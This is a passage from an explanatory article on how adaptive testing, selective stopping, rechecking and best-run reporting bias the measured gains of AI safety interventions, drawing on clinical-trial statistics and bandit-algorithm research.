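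The signs can also be reversed. Suppose a company tests a prototype on one user after another and declares it promising as soon as its average score crosses an upper line. The company discards the prototype if that doesn't happen within a set number of users. Shin and colleagues simulated such a test with scores that had a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test stopped when the average of t scores reached 0.84/√t, or after ten scores. They chose a low line and a short test to make the biases easy to see.

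| Runs counted | Bias of the final average |
|---|---|
| All runs | +0.22 |
| Runs that crossed the line | +0.75 |
| Runs that never crossed it | −0.16 |

Together these figures imply that about 42% of runs crossed the line. Discarded prototypes are better than their low scores by 0.16 on average, even though scores overall are too high, with a bias of +0.22.

Similarly, B's score in the running example is on average 0.9 points too low if a laboratory chose B in advance, but 1.2 points too high if the developer adopted B because it won.

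### Unequal interventions

When one option is clearly better than the rest, luck rarely decides the winner and the curse is weaker. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose estimates had a standard error of 1 and whose true values lay a fixed distance apart. Their first figures contained an error, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a published correction, gave new ones:

| Gap between true values | Average overstatement of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
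|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the standard error is 4.6 points, a gap of 1 in this table equals 4.6 points of safety gain, and the overstatement is about 2.5 points.

The original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1, and 0.05 instead of 0.21 for a gap of 2. These wrong figures match the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option. Smith and Winkler wanted to measure disappointment, which is the winning estimate minus the true value of the option that won.

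Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, have names for both quantities. The selective winner's curse compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value, and the global winner's curse compares it with the true value of the best option. They are linked by

selective curse − global curse = regret,

where regret is the loss from adopting a worse option than the best one available.

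Suppose that a developer runs 100 tests on each of two interventions, one of which truly fails 25% of the time and the other 30%. With a baseline of 40%, the true gains are 15 and 10 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√((0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70)/100) = 6.3 points.

The true difference of 5 points is only 0.79 standard errors, so the worse intervention comes out ahead 21% of the time. Choosing it loses 5 points of true gain, so the regret averages 1.07 points across all studies. The winner's score is on average 0.77 points above 15, the true gain of the better intervention, and 1.84 points above the winner's own true gain. The second figure is larger by 1.07 points because the winner's true gain is, on average, that far below 15.

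The selective curse matters to users of the adopted model, because they get the true gain of the intervention that won. Someone who wants to know how well the best candidate could have worked needs the global curse, which is smaller.

### Good interventions dropped after bad luck

So the developer drops the better of these two interventions in about one study in five. Adding more interventions makes this more likely. The better one leads after 100 tests in only about 58% of studies when it competes against three that each fail 30% of the time.

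The developer can't spot the mistake from the scores. When the better of the two interventions loses, its first 100 tests show a failure rate of 29% on average, so it looks much like an intervention that fails 30% of the time. The developer then runs 300 more tests on the winner and learns that its gain is closer to 10 points than the first round suggested, but never learns that the other intervention would have gained 15. If the developer publishes the low score, other laboratories may avoid the method too.

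March, who had written about postdecision surprises in 1984, later studied this other side of selection. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and are especially likely to reject risky and novel ones.

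The book chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) uses restaurants as an example. People seldom go back after a bad meal, so a good restaurant that had one bad evening keeps its poor reputation with them.

A learner's estimate can be too low even if they only sample an option less after a poor start, rather than avoiding it completely. In one example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), the learner observes two results, then takes ten more if their average is above the true mean and one more if it is below. On average, the final estimate is too low by 0.14 standard deviations of a single result, and it falls below the true mean 59% of the time.

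Denrell's general formula is easy to apply to the safety tests. Suppose that an intervention gets n first tests, then h more if the early score is above the true mean and l more if it is below. In the notation of the running example,

bias = −s × n(h − l)/(√(2π)(n + l)(n + h)).

When each intervention gets 100 first tests and then either 300 more or none, the bias is −1.4 points. Giving the interventions that start poorly 50 more tests instead of none shrinks the bias to −0.8 points.

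Denrell finds the effect even among learners who don't rely naively on averages. These learners start with correct beliefs about how good options generally are and update them by Bayes' rule, which takes the number of tests into account. Their final beliefs are correct on average across many options. But if better early results lead to more testing, and both the true values and the results follow bell curves, more than half of these learners still end up with a belief below that average.

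Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias against unlucky options, but it also means staying longer with options that really are poor. For a developer, that means running more tests. In the earlier example, one intervention fails 25% of the time and three fail 30%. With 400 tests on each, the best one would lead in about 87% of studies instead of 58%, but the study would need 1,600 tests instead of 700.

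Some of the improvement requires no extra tests. The running example uses 300 of its 700 tests on the winner after the choice, which measures the winner more precisely but cannot correct a wrong choice. Dividing all 700 tests equally before choosing would raise the chance of adopting the best intervention from 58% to about 69%. Sequential halving would reach about the same figure within 700 tests by testing all four interventions 87 times each, then the two highest scorers 175 more times each. It would also give the winner 262 tests, compared with 175 under the equal split.

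## Which other testing choices change the direction?

In the running example, the developer decides in advance to run 700 tests, gives the extra ones to the leader and knows the baseline exactly. In practice, developers stop when a result looks good enough, recheck results that look wrong and sometimes run the same test several times. They also have to measure the baseline, and they may choose to repair whichever behaviour scored worst. Nearly all of these practices make the gain look larger than it is.

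### Stopping at a good score

Suppose that a developer tests an intervention until the model behaves safely for the first time, and then stops. The score is 100% if that happens on the first test, 50% if it happens on the second and 33% if it happens on the third. Shin and colleagues work out the average. If the model truly passes a share p of its tests, then

average score = p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p),

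which is larger than p for every p between 0 and 1. An intervention that passes 70% of the time would score 83% on average. Against a baseline that passes 60% of the time, its gain would look like 23 points instead of 10.

Requiring more than a single pass before stopping doesn't remove the bias. Shin and colleagues cite a 1968 proof by Starr and Woodroofe that covers testing until the average score crosses an upper limit. The limit can change after every test, as long as the tester sets all the limits in advance and the average is certain to cross one eventually. The average score when testing stops is then biased upward. In terms of the covariance identity, high averages go with fewer tests because a high score ends the testing.

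They also quote a result for the size of the bias under one natural stopping rule. The developer counts how many more tests the model has passed than the baseline would have passed on average, and stops when this lead reaches b. For pass/fail tests, this overstates the gain by roughly p(1 − p)/b, where p is the model's true pass rate. If the true gain is 10 points and the required lead is 10 passes, the study takes about 100 tests on average and overstates the gain by about 2 points. Requiring a lead of 20 doubles the average number of tests and halves the error. An intervention that does nothing would also reach a lead of 10 if the developer kept testing long enough, and its gain would then appear to be 2.4 points on average.

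Budgets usually put an end to such patience. Suppose that the developer plans 200 tests, but looks at the results after 100 and stops there if the gain exceeds 15 points. Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2023), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, quote a formula by Emerson for two-stage studies of this kind. With n tests before the look, m planned after it, a limit of c and a true gain of g,

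bias = s × m/(n + m) × φ((c − g)/s),

where s is the standard error after n tests and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a true gain of 10 points this gives only +0.5 points, but that average combines two very different groups of studies:

| Studies | Share of all studies | Average measured gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 100 tests | 14% | 17.3 | +7.3 |
| Continued to 200 tests | 86% | 9.4 | −0.6 |
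| All | 100% | 10.5 | +0.5 |

Robertson and colleagues describe the same pattern in clinical trials of 40, 100 and 620 patients with one interim analysis at the halfway point. Trials that stop early overstate the benefit, especially when they are small, while trials that continue understate it by a smaller amount. Averaged over all trials, the benefit is slightly overstated.

### What happened in clinical trials

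Medicine has the best evidence on stopping, because doctors sometimes end a trial early when a new treatment seems to be working. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 such trials with 424 others that addressed the same 63 questions but did not stop early. Reviewers who could not see the results judged which trials were similar enough to match.

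The comparison used relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the matching trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the matching trials showed a 20% cut in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the matching trials taken together showed no statistically significant benefit.

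After Bassler and colleagues accounted for trial size, a formal stopping rule did not protect against this. The large gaps occurred in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or strokes.

Several statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters in the medical journal *JAMA*. Berry, Carlin and Connor pointed out that a trial stops early only if its results are very good, so comparing stopped trials with the rest is like moving patients who did well into the treatment group after the fact and then finding that the treatment works. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results. They argued that the average over all trials is very nearly right and that leaving out the stopped ones would bias it.

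The table above shows why an average over all trials can be right even when the stopped ones are far off. The errors of the stopped trials and the others cancel when weighted by the number of tests, as the covariance identity implies. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, confirmed this for trials with standard stopping rules. Combining all the trials gave an unbiased estimate of the benefit, and excluding the stopped ones made the estimate too low.

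This also means that the factor of 0.71 is probably too extreme, because some of the matching trials may have had stopping rules that they never triggered, and such trials understate the benefit. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori accepted this in their reply to the letters, although they expected the effect to be small. They also compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and still found a factor of 0.85. They suspected that real collections of trials don't fully meet the theory's assumptions. For example, an early success may discourage further trials that would have corrected it.

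The two sides were mostly describing different readers. Early stopping does little to mislead a reader who can average every trial on a question, but a reader who has only the stopped trial will usually overestimate the treatment's benefit. Someone reading about a single announced safety gain is more often in the second position.

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, avoided having to find a fair comparison by simulating a million trials with known true effects. They modelled the trials on real ones that had stopped early, with about 500 patients each. About 5% of the simulated trials stopped early for benefit. In these, the estimated relative reduction in risk was a median of 14.9 percentage points above the true value, and nearly nine in ten of the estimates were too high.

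In the simulation, selecting trials with a statistically significant benefit led to overstatement even without early stopping. The median overstatement was 5.3 points when the same kind of trial ran to its planned end, and 2.3 points in large trials that stopped early. The number of events mattered most, and a stricter stopping limit helped surprisingly little. Liu and Garrison found that about 250 events were necessary to keep the overstatement below 5 points. That number depends on their assumptions about how often new drugs work, so it doesn't carry over directly to AI tests. Still, the counterpart of an event in AI tests is an observed failure, and 100 tests with a 30% failure rate produce only 30.

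Stopping because of bad results has the opposite effect. It is another way of testing promising interventions more, since only those with decent early scores reach the later tests. Bowden and Trippa describe a cancer trial design that treats 13 patients and continues to 34 only if at least four of the first 13 respond. If the true response rate is 30%, the measured rate is 3.1 percentage points too low on average. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* for lack of benefit concludes that the overall bias is often small because such stops are usually unlikely, but that trials that do stop can understate the effect substantially.

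All of these calculations assume a rule written in advance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting clinical trials, warns that people who look at the data without a plan after very few events are likely to catch the results at "a random extreme". It asks authors to state why a trial ended early and who decided to end it. An AI developer who checks a running evaluation on a dashboard and ends it when the number looks right is in much the same situation.

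### Rechecking bad results

Developers often suspect a bug or a strange batch of questions when a score is surprisingly bad, but not when it is good, so they run more tests after bad scores. This reverses the effect of testing promising interventions more, even though it feels like diligence.

If an intervention has a true gain of 10 points, the measured gain after 100 tests will be above 10 half the time, averaging 13.7 in those cases and 6.3 in the rest. Another 100 tests move either average halfway back to 10.

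| When the developer runs 100 more tests | Gain after a good start | Gain after a bad start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a good start | 11.8 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Only after a bad start | 13.7 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| Always | 11.8 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

The gain is 0.9 points too low under the first rule and 0.9 points too high under the second. No other way of choosing between 100 and 200 tests could produce a larger bias in either direction. Posch, Klinglmueller and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment*, give a general limit for studies with two stages. Adapted to this case, it is

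largest bias = 0.4 × s × (n/fewest tests − n/most tests),

where n is the number of tests in the first stage and s is their standard error. Here that is 0.4 × 4.6 × (1 − ½), or 0.9 points. Even if the developer could add an unlimited number of tests, the bias could not exceed 1.8 points.

Posch and colleagues mainly studied blinded reassessment, in which researchers decide how many more patients to recruit without knowing who received which treatment. The decision depends only on how much outcomes vary across both groups combined. A large difference between the groups increases that variation, so a lucky early result leads researchers to recruit more patients. This biases the measured effect downward, though only slightly in Posch and colleagues' simulations unless the first stage was small.

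Something similar happens with pass/fail tests if a developer keeps adding tests until the standard error is low enough. When failure rates are below 50%, a higher measured rate has a larger standard error, so bad results get more testing and the measured safety gain is too high. The effect is only about 0.2 percentage points with 100 initial tests, a true failure rate of 30% and a target standard error of 3 percentage points.

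Bowden and Trippa give an example in which researchers extend a trial because the result is promising but not yet convincing. After 100 patients on each of two treatments, they calculate a test statistic z, which is the measured difference divided by its standard error. They give up if z is below 1 and declare success if it is above 2.74. In between, they recruit enough extra patients to have an 80% chance of a significant result, assuming the difference measured so far is correct. They need more than 600 extra patients per treatment if z is just above 1, but hardly any if it is just below 2.74.

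When the true difference is large, z seldom falls below 1, so the trials that add patients are those with weaker early results. The measured difference was too large in the calculations, which assumed a response rate of 30% for one treatment and between 45% and 65% for the other. AI developers follow a rough version of this rule if they run extra tests when a gain almost reaches significance but not when it does.

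### When evaluators look for failures

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* deliberately runs more trials of scenarios with bad results. It takes these trials from 824 recorded ones, which cover 70 scenarios where an AI agent handles airline customers. For each scenario, Thompson sampling draws a plausible failure rate based on the results so far. The method multiplies this rate by a score from 1 to 5 for the damage a failure would do, then runs the scenario with the highest product.

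Here the algorithm treats a failure as a success, so the theory of optimistic sampling applies with failures in place of passes. With a fixed budget, each scenario's measured failure rate is too low on average, at least if every scenario starts with one trial. If a developer tests a modified model this way and already knows the baseline, the measured safety gain is too high on average.

The combined results err in the other direction by far more. By the paper's figures, about 44 of the first 50 trials ended in failure, compared with about 22 when the evaluator spread the trials evenly. The overall failure rate of 88% is a poor measure of how often the agent fails on a typical request because it mostly reflects the choice of scenarios.

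The method is designed to find harmful failures quickly, not to estimate how common they are, so neither error is a flaw in it. The paper notes that estimating average accuracy can call for the opposite strategy of many scenarios with few trials each. It also warns against treating a scenario with few trials as "verified safe". With 50 trials for 70 scenarios, at least 20 scenarios get no trials.

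The main danger in a before-and-after comparison is changing the method between the two measurements. If a developer first searches for failures in the original model and then tests the repaired model on an even spread of scenarios, the failure rate could fall from 88% to 44% without any improvement in the model.

### Keeping the best run

So far we have assumed that every test counts towards the final score. A developer who runs the same evaluation several times and reports only the best run discards the other runs based on their results.

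Reporting the best of several runs of one intervention produces a winner's curse, just as picking the best of several interventions does. Suppose a developer runs five evaluations of 100 tests each on an intervention with a true failure rate of 30%. Each run has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the expected maximum of five standard normal draws is 1.16. The best run therefore overstates the gain by 4.6 × 1.16 = 5.3 points on average, so a true gain of 10 points looks like 15.3. The overstatement is 2.6 points with two runs and about 7 with ten. Averaging all five runs would remove the bias and give a standard error of 2 points.

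A milder habit is to keep the first run if it looks good and otherwise replace it with a second. This still overstates the gain on average because it discards only unlucky first runs, though it looks less like cherry-picking because the developer never compares the two runs. If the developer replaces every first run that shows a gain below 10 points, the reported gain is 1.8 points too high on average. That is twice the bias from adding 100 tests to a bad first run, because here the bad run is discarded entirely.

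Runs differ partly because of the seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) changed only the seed for the model's answers, using 16 seeds on each benchmark, and found that scores varied far more than expected, especially on benchmarks with few questions. Keeping the best run therefore distorts scores most on small test sets.

Training has seeds too, and these can matter even more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the variation between training runs was about twice the usual margin of error of ±3.4 points. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a self-improvement method based on majority votes changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs. The average is close to zero, but someone who kept only the best run would have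 reported a gain of 4 points.

Keeping the best of several trained models differs from keeping the best of several test runs because the models themselves vary. Part of the winner's lead comes from luck in the tests, and part comes from a lucky training run, which stays with that model. Suppose the chance variation between training runs is 9.2 points, twice the 4.6-point standard error of a test run. The two combine to 10.2 points, and the best of five models scores 11.9 points above the average for the training method. Only a fifth of that lead, 2.4 points, comes from luck in the tests.

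The figure is therefore 2.4 points too high for people who use that model, but the full 11.9 points too high for another laboratory that adopts the training method, because it must train its own model.

### Measuring the baseline

A known baseline kept the earlier examples simple, but most developers have to measure theirs. The bias of the gain is then

bias of gain = bias of baseline failure rate − bias of intervention failure rate.

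If both rates are too high by the same amount, the gain has no bias. When a bandit algorithm treats the baseline as one more option, the baseline's rate is usually too high by more than the intervention's, as in the trials that Villar and colleagues simulated, so the gain comes out too large. The size of this error depends partly on how many tests the baseline and the intervention each get before the adaptive part begins.

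*A burn-in(g) question* (Tang, Baas and colleagues, 2026) studies this for clinical trials that compare a new treatment with a standard one. The trials begin with a "burn-in", in which both treatments get the same fixed number of patients. After that, each patient's chance of receiving a treatment equals the probability that it is the better one, given the results so far. The paper calculates the bias exactly, without simulation, for trials of 60 and 240 patients and true differences of 10, 20 and 40 percentage points.

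The measured difference was mostly too large. The exceptions occurred in trials of 60 patients when the new treatment's success rate was 50% or less, so its results varied more than the standard treatment's. In safety tests, the intervention's pass rate will often be above 50%. In the running example, the intervention passes 70% of its tests and the baseline 60%, so the baseline's results vary more.

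A longer burn-in generally reduced the bias, and did so faster when the true difference was large. With the same burn-in, the bias tended to be larger in the larger trial, because a longer adaptive phase gives early luck more influence over how many patients each treatment gets. A burn-in of 63 patients per treatment in a trial of 240 kept the largest bias to about 0.5 percentage points. If accurate estimates are the priority, Tang and colleagues recommend a burn-in of more than a quarter of the trial's patients for each treatment, or more than half in total.

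A baseline with a fixed number of tests adds only chance error, but testing both sides equally often can still bias the comparison if the number of tests depends on the results. Shin and colleagues simulated an experiment that alternates between two options and stops when the first has a convincing lead over the second, or after 200 tests. The first option's average was too high and the second's was too low, so both errors inflated the measured difference. This happened whether or not the options truly differed.

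A developer can also bias the baseline by rechecking it selectively. Suppose the original model's true failure rate is 40%, and the developer measures it with 100 tests. The developer runs 100 more only when the measured rate is below 40%, because a low baseline makes the intervention's gain look disappointing. The baseline's measured failure rate will then be about 1 point too high on average, and the gain will be too large by the same amount. If the baseline was instead chosen because it did best in an earlier comparison, its measured failure rate will be too low and the gain too small.

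### Repairing the worst score

Even a baseline with a fixed number of tests can mislead if developers use its result to choose what to repair. They often measure many kinds of misbehaviour, work on the worst, and then report how far the failure rate fell from that first measurement.

Suppose a model has ten kinds of misbehaviour, each with a true failure rate of 40%, and the developer runs 100 tests on each. The standard error is 4.9 points, and the expected maximum of ten standard normal draws is 1.54, so the highest measured rate will average about 47.5%. If the developer then applies an intervention that does nothing to that behaviour and runs 100 new tests, the measured rate will average 40%, and the intervention will seem to have cut the rate by 7.5 points on average. An intervention that truly cuts the rate by 10 points will seem to cut it by 17.5.

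This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Picking the worst baseline overstates the gain, just as picking the best intervention does. The two biases add up if the developer tries several interventions on the worst behaviour and reports the best, because luck has then raised the baseline failure rate and lowered the one measured after the intervention.

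Like the winner's curse, the effect is weaker when the behaviours truly differ. If the true failure rates are spread around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the worst of ten will measure about 17 points above the average, but only about 3 of those points will be due to luck. The developer can remove those 3 points by testing the original model again after choosing the behaviour and using only the new result as the baseline.

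## How large is the downward bias?

In the running example, the measured gain of an intervention named in advance was 0.9 points too low on average, but this figure depends on the study design. A short calculation gives the largest possible bias for studies with two rounds of testing. Algorithms that reallocate after every test are harder to analyse, and a precise formula for their bias appeared only in 2026.

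### Retesting above a cut-off

Suppose a developer runs n tests on an intervention, then runs m more only if the first-round score passes a cut-off. The first-round error is s × Z, where s is the standard error and Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. If the cut-off is c standard errors above the true value, the developer retests when Z is greater than c.

Without a second round, the errors would average zero. A second round shrinks the first-round error to n/(n + m) of its size, because the new tests add no error on average. It therefore removes a share m/(n + m) of the error, but only in studies where Z exceeds c. If all other studies count as zero, the average of Z over those studies is φ(c), the height of the standard normal curve at c. Hence

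bias = −s × φ(c) × m/(n + m).

The curve is highest at c = 0, where φ is 0.40, and the last factor approaches 1 as m grows. The bias therefore cannot exceed 0.40 first-round standard errors, and it comes close only if the cut-off equals the true value and the second round is very large. In that case, half the studies end almost exactly at the true value and the other half stay 0.80 first-round standard errors too low on average.

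With 100 first tests and a failure rate of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the limit is 1.8 points. The bias falls quickly as the cut-off moves away from the true value:

| Distance between cut-off and true value | Limit, in standard errors | Bias with 300 more tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.40 | −1.4 points |
| 4.6 points | 0.24 | −0.8 points |
| 9.2 points | 0.05 | −0.2 points |
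| 13.7 points | 0.004 | −0.02 points |

Luck has little influence on the number of tests when the cut-off is far from the true value, because the developer hardly ever retests if it is far above and nearly always retests if it is far below.

The size of the first round affects the bias most. The limit is 3.7 points with 25 tests in the first round and 0.9 points with 400.

Readers rarely know the cut-off. Graf, Gutjahr and Brannath (2015), in *Precision of maximum likelihood estimation in adaptive designs*, point out that even clinical trials need not set their adaptation rules in advance, so the rules are usually unknown. The limit of 0.40 is useful here because it holds for any way of deciding on the second round, as the general limit from Posch and colleagues implies.

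### Retesting only the leader

When K equally good interventions compete and the developer retests only the leader, the bias of an intervention named in advance approaches −s × e/K as the second round grows, where e is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The table compares this limit with the leader's first-round overstatement, s × e:

| Interventions | Limit of the downward bias, in standard errors | Leader's first-round overstatement, in standard errors | Both in points, with 100 first tests |
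|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.3 and 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 1.2 and 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.54 | 0.7 and 7.1 |
| 150 | 0.02 | 2.65 | 0.1 and 12.1 |

The downward bias almost vanishes with many candidates because any given one rarely leads. Going from 10 candidates to 150 raises e by about 70% but makes each candidate 15 times less likely to get the second round. Shin and colleagues note that e grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln K). The formula is only a guide to the rate of growth, since it gives 3.2 for 150 candidates instead of 2.65.

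The winner's curse is not divided by K, because every study has a leader. *Conditional Estimation in Two-stage Adaptive Designs* (2016) describes this upward bias as well known in trials that continue only the best treatment. With 150 candidates and 300 further tests of the leader, the leader's pooled average is still 3 points too high, while the average for an intervention named in advance is only 0.06 points too low.

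The downward bias returns if the developer retests more than one candidate. Suppose 150 equally good interventions compete and the better half go on to a second round. The cut-off is then close to each intervention's true value, and the limit is back at about 0.40 standard errors. If the best tenth go on, the limit is about 0.18. A large search that retests many of its candidates can therefore understate the typical candidate by nearly as much as a small study can.

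### Reallocating after every test

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, study index algorithms. These give each option an index, calculated from its average so far and its number of tests, and always test the option with the highest index. The best-known example is UCB1, a version of the upper confidence bound rule, with

index = average + √(2 ln t)/√n,

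where t counts all tests so far and n counts the option's own. Other versions replace √(2 ln t) with another function f, and a larger f means more exploration.

An option's index falls as it gets more tests, so the algorithm keeps all the indices roughly equal. Suppose that luck raises one option's average by one standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. The algorithm will keep testing this option until its bonus, f/√n, has fallen by the same amount. Increasing n by a small fraction d lowers the bonus by about d × f/(2√n), so

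d = 2σ/f.

Wang and colleagues call f the effective exploration rate. For index rules of other forms, they define it as

−2n^(3/2) × (change in the index per extra test)/(change in the index per unit of average).

The higher this rate, the less a lucky streak affects the number of tests.

The covariance identity turns this response into a bias. An average that is one standard error too high goes with 2σ/f more tests, as a fraction of the usual number, so the average's bias is about

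−(2σ/f) × r standard errors.

The factor r depends on how the option compares with the others:

- For an inferior option, r is 1.
- For one of k options tied for best, r is 1 − 1/k. These options share almost the whole budget, so extra tests for one must come from the others, which weakens the response to luck.
- For an option that is uniquely best, r is 0, because it gets nearly all the tests whatever its early luck.

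Wang and colleagues prove that the formula becomes exact as the study grows longer, if the exploration bonus is large enough relative to the spread of the scores. When one option is uniquely best, they show that its bias shrinks faster than the square of its standard error, so its average is practically unbiased. The formula does not cover Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy, because their allocations can remain unpredictable even in long studies.

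For UCB1 with 10,000 trials, f is √(2 ln 10,000) = 4.29. If two options are tied and single scores have a variance of 1, the formula gives

expected Z-statistic = −½ × 1/4.29 = −0.12.

The Z-statistic is an average's error divided by its standard error, calculated from the number of tests the option actually received. The average itself has twice as large a bias, at −0.23 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at the usual number of tests. The Z-statistic is less biased because it weights each error by the square root of the number of tests, so errors from longer runs count more. This removes half the bias, and weighting by the full number of tests would remove all of it.

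A variance of 1 lies just outside the theorem's conditions for UCB1, so these figures are approximate. Pass/fail tests with a 50% failure rate meet the conditions. Their standard deviation is 0.5, so the average is too low by 0.12 standard errors. With about 5,000 tests of each option, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the bias is less than 0.1. The winner's curse from picking the better of two independent averages would be 0.56 standard errors, nearly five times as large.

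More testing barely reduces the bias when it is measured in standard errors. Increasing the number of trials from 10,000 to a million lowers it only from 0.12 to 0.10 standard errors. In percentage points, the bias becomes much smaller because the standard error itself shrinks.

If one intervention fails 40% of its tests and the other fails 50%, the indices balance when the weaker one has had about 880 of the 10,000 tests. Its average pass rate is then too low by about 0.4 percentage points, or 0.23 of its standard error, while the better one's is almost unbiased. The measured difference between them is therefore about 0.4 points too large. Wang and colleagues treat this bias as minor because it shrinks in proportion to the square of the standard error as the study grows. But in a study of this length, the weaker intervention's pass rate is understated by more than a tied intervention's would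 be, in both points and standard errors.

Real interventions are rarely exactly tied. Wang and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that options behave as if tied when their true values differ by much less than f/√T, where T is the total number of trials. For UCB1 with 10,000 trials, f/√T is 4.3 points, so interventions one point apart would probably count as tied.

A bias of even a small fraction of a standard error can affect a statistical test. Wang and colleagues consider three tied options, 1,000 trials and a one-sided test of whether an option's true value is below a stated figure. The test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but the rate calculated from the formula is 6.8%, and it is still 6.6% with 10,000 trials. A test in the opposite direction raises too few false alarms. In a two-sided test the two errors cancel to a first approximation, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval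 is still nearly correct.

A developer can reduce the bias by exploring more, but this raises the algorithm's regret, the total score lost by testing inferior options. Regret grows with f², while the bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks with 1/f, so halving the bias roughly quadruples the regret. In a clinical trial, more regret means that more patients get a worse treatment. In an AI evaluation, a failed test usually wastes only computing time and money, so a developer can explore much more than a hospital can.

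### Bounds that cover every rule

Shin and colleagues derived limits on the bias that hold for any rule for sampling and stopping, as long as the option is chosen in advance and extreme scores are rare enough. Pass/fail scores always meet the second condition.

The limits use an effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/N, where N is the number of tests an option receives. In the running example, an intervention gets 100 tests in three-quarters of studies and 400 in the rest. The average number of tests is 175, but the effective sample size is only 123, because small samples raise the average of 1/N more than large samples lower it.

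In its simpler form, the bound is

size of bias ≤ σ × √(4e(1 + ln(n_eff/b))/n_eff),

where n_eff is the effective sample size, b is the smallest number of tests the option can receive and e is Euler's number, 2.718. For pass/fail scores, σ is at most 0.5. The running example has b = 100, so the bound is 16 points. A second form of the bound lowers this to about 10 points, still more than ten times the actual bias of 0.9.

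The bound is loose partly because it must also cover stopping rules such as waiting for a fixed lead. Shin and colleagues show that if the tester measures this lead against the true mean and scores build up continuously, the average is too high by exactly σ/√n_eff, or one standard error at the effective sample size. No bound that covers this rule can be smaller, so their bound can be improved by at most a logarithmic factor. A reader who knows that the developer ran only two rounds, and always completed the first, can use the much tighter limit of 0.40 first-round standard errors.

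### Sizes in simulated trials

Clinical trials often have few patients, so the bias can be large in percentage points. It also depends on how strongly the design responds to early results.

The urn design, known as randomised play-the-winner, responds mildly. Bowden and Trippa simulated it 50,000 times with 25 patients for several pairs of success rates, and concluded that the downward bias from this kind of randomisation is generally small. The reason is visible after three patients. In their version, the first two patients always get different treatments, and the urn then holds four balls. A treatment that succeeded with its first patient has one more ball than it would have had after a failure, so its chance of getting the third patient is 25 percentage points higher. If p is the treatment's success rate, its bias is then

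−p(1 − p)/8.

At a success rate of 50%, the bias is −3.1 points, compared with −6.25 points in the three-test example from Nie and colleagues, where the leader always gets the third test. The urn halves the bias because the third allocation depends half as strongly on the treatment's first result.

Simon's two-stage design, the cancer trial that continues from 13 patients to 34 only if at least four respond, has a bias of −3.1 points when the true response rate is 30%, −2.3 points at 20% and −2.1 points at 40%. The bias is largest at 30% because that rate is the closest of the three to the trial's sharp cut-off, which lies between three and four responses out of 13 (about 23% and 31%).

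The exact figures agree well with the formula for a cut-off. At a true rate of 30%, the standard error after the first 13 patients is 12.7 points, and the bias is about a quarter of that. The measured rate averages 18% in the 42% of trials that stop early and 33% in those that continue.

The bandit rules simulated by Villar and colleagues had much larger biases. The "current belief" rule is greedy, the Gittins index adds a bonus for what doctors could still learn about a treatment, and the Whittle index adjusts that bonus to the number of patients left. The table gives averages over 10,000 simulated trials of 148 patients:

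| Rule | Average patients on the standard treatment | Measured success, standard treatment | Measured success, new treatment | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current belief | 32 | 14.4% | 42.1% | 27.7 points |
| Whittle index | 16 | 19.8% | 48.6% | 28.8 points |
| Gittins index | 19 | 22.8% | 49.6% | 26.8 points |
| True values | – | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

All three rules overstated the new treatment's advantage by 7 to 9 points. These biases are far larger than those in the two-round examples because the rules start to favour a treatment after only a few patients, when estimates are still imprecise. The standard error after a single patient is nearly 50 points.

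The current belief rule had the largest biases even though it gave the standard treatment more patients on average than the other rules. Its allocations varied the most from trial to trial, and in 17% of trials it stopped giving patients the better treatment. This happened in 3% of trials with the Whittle index and in 0.4% with the Gittins index.

Villar and colleagues also simulated a trial with four treatments and 423 patients, in which every fourth patient got the standard treatment and the Gittins index divided the rest among the new ones. They reserved patients for the standard treatment mainly to make the trial better at detecting an effective treatment, and the chance of doing so rose from 43% to 92%. This change also removes the bias in the standard treatment's average, so the measured advantage of a new treatment named in advance is too small instead of too large.

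## Which interventions do AI developers test again?

The downward bias arises only if the developer measures the same intervention more than once, tests it more if its early scores are good, and pools all the tests, early and late, into its final score.

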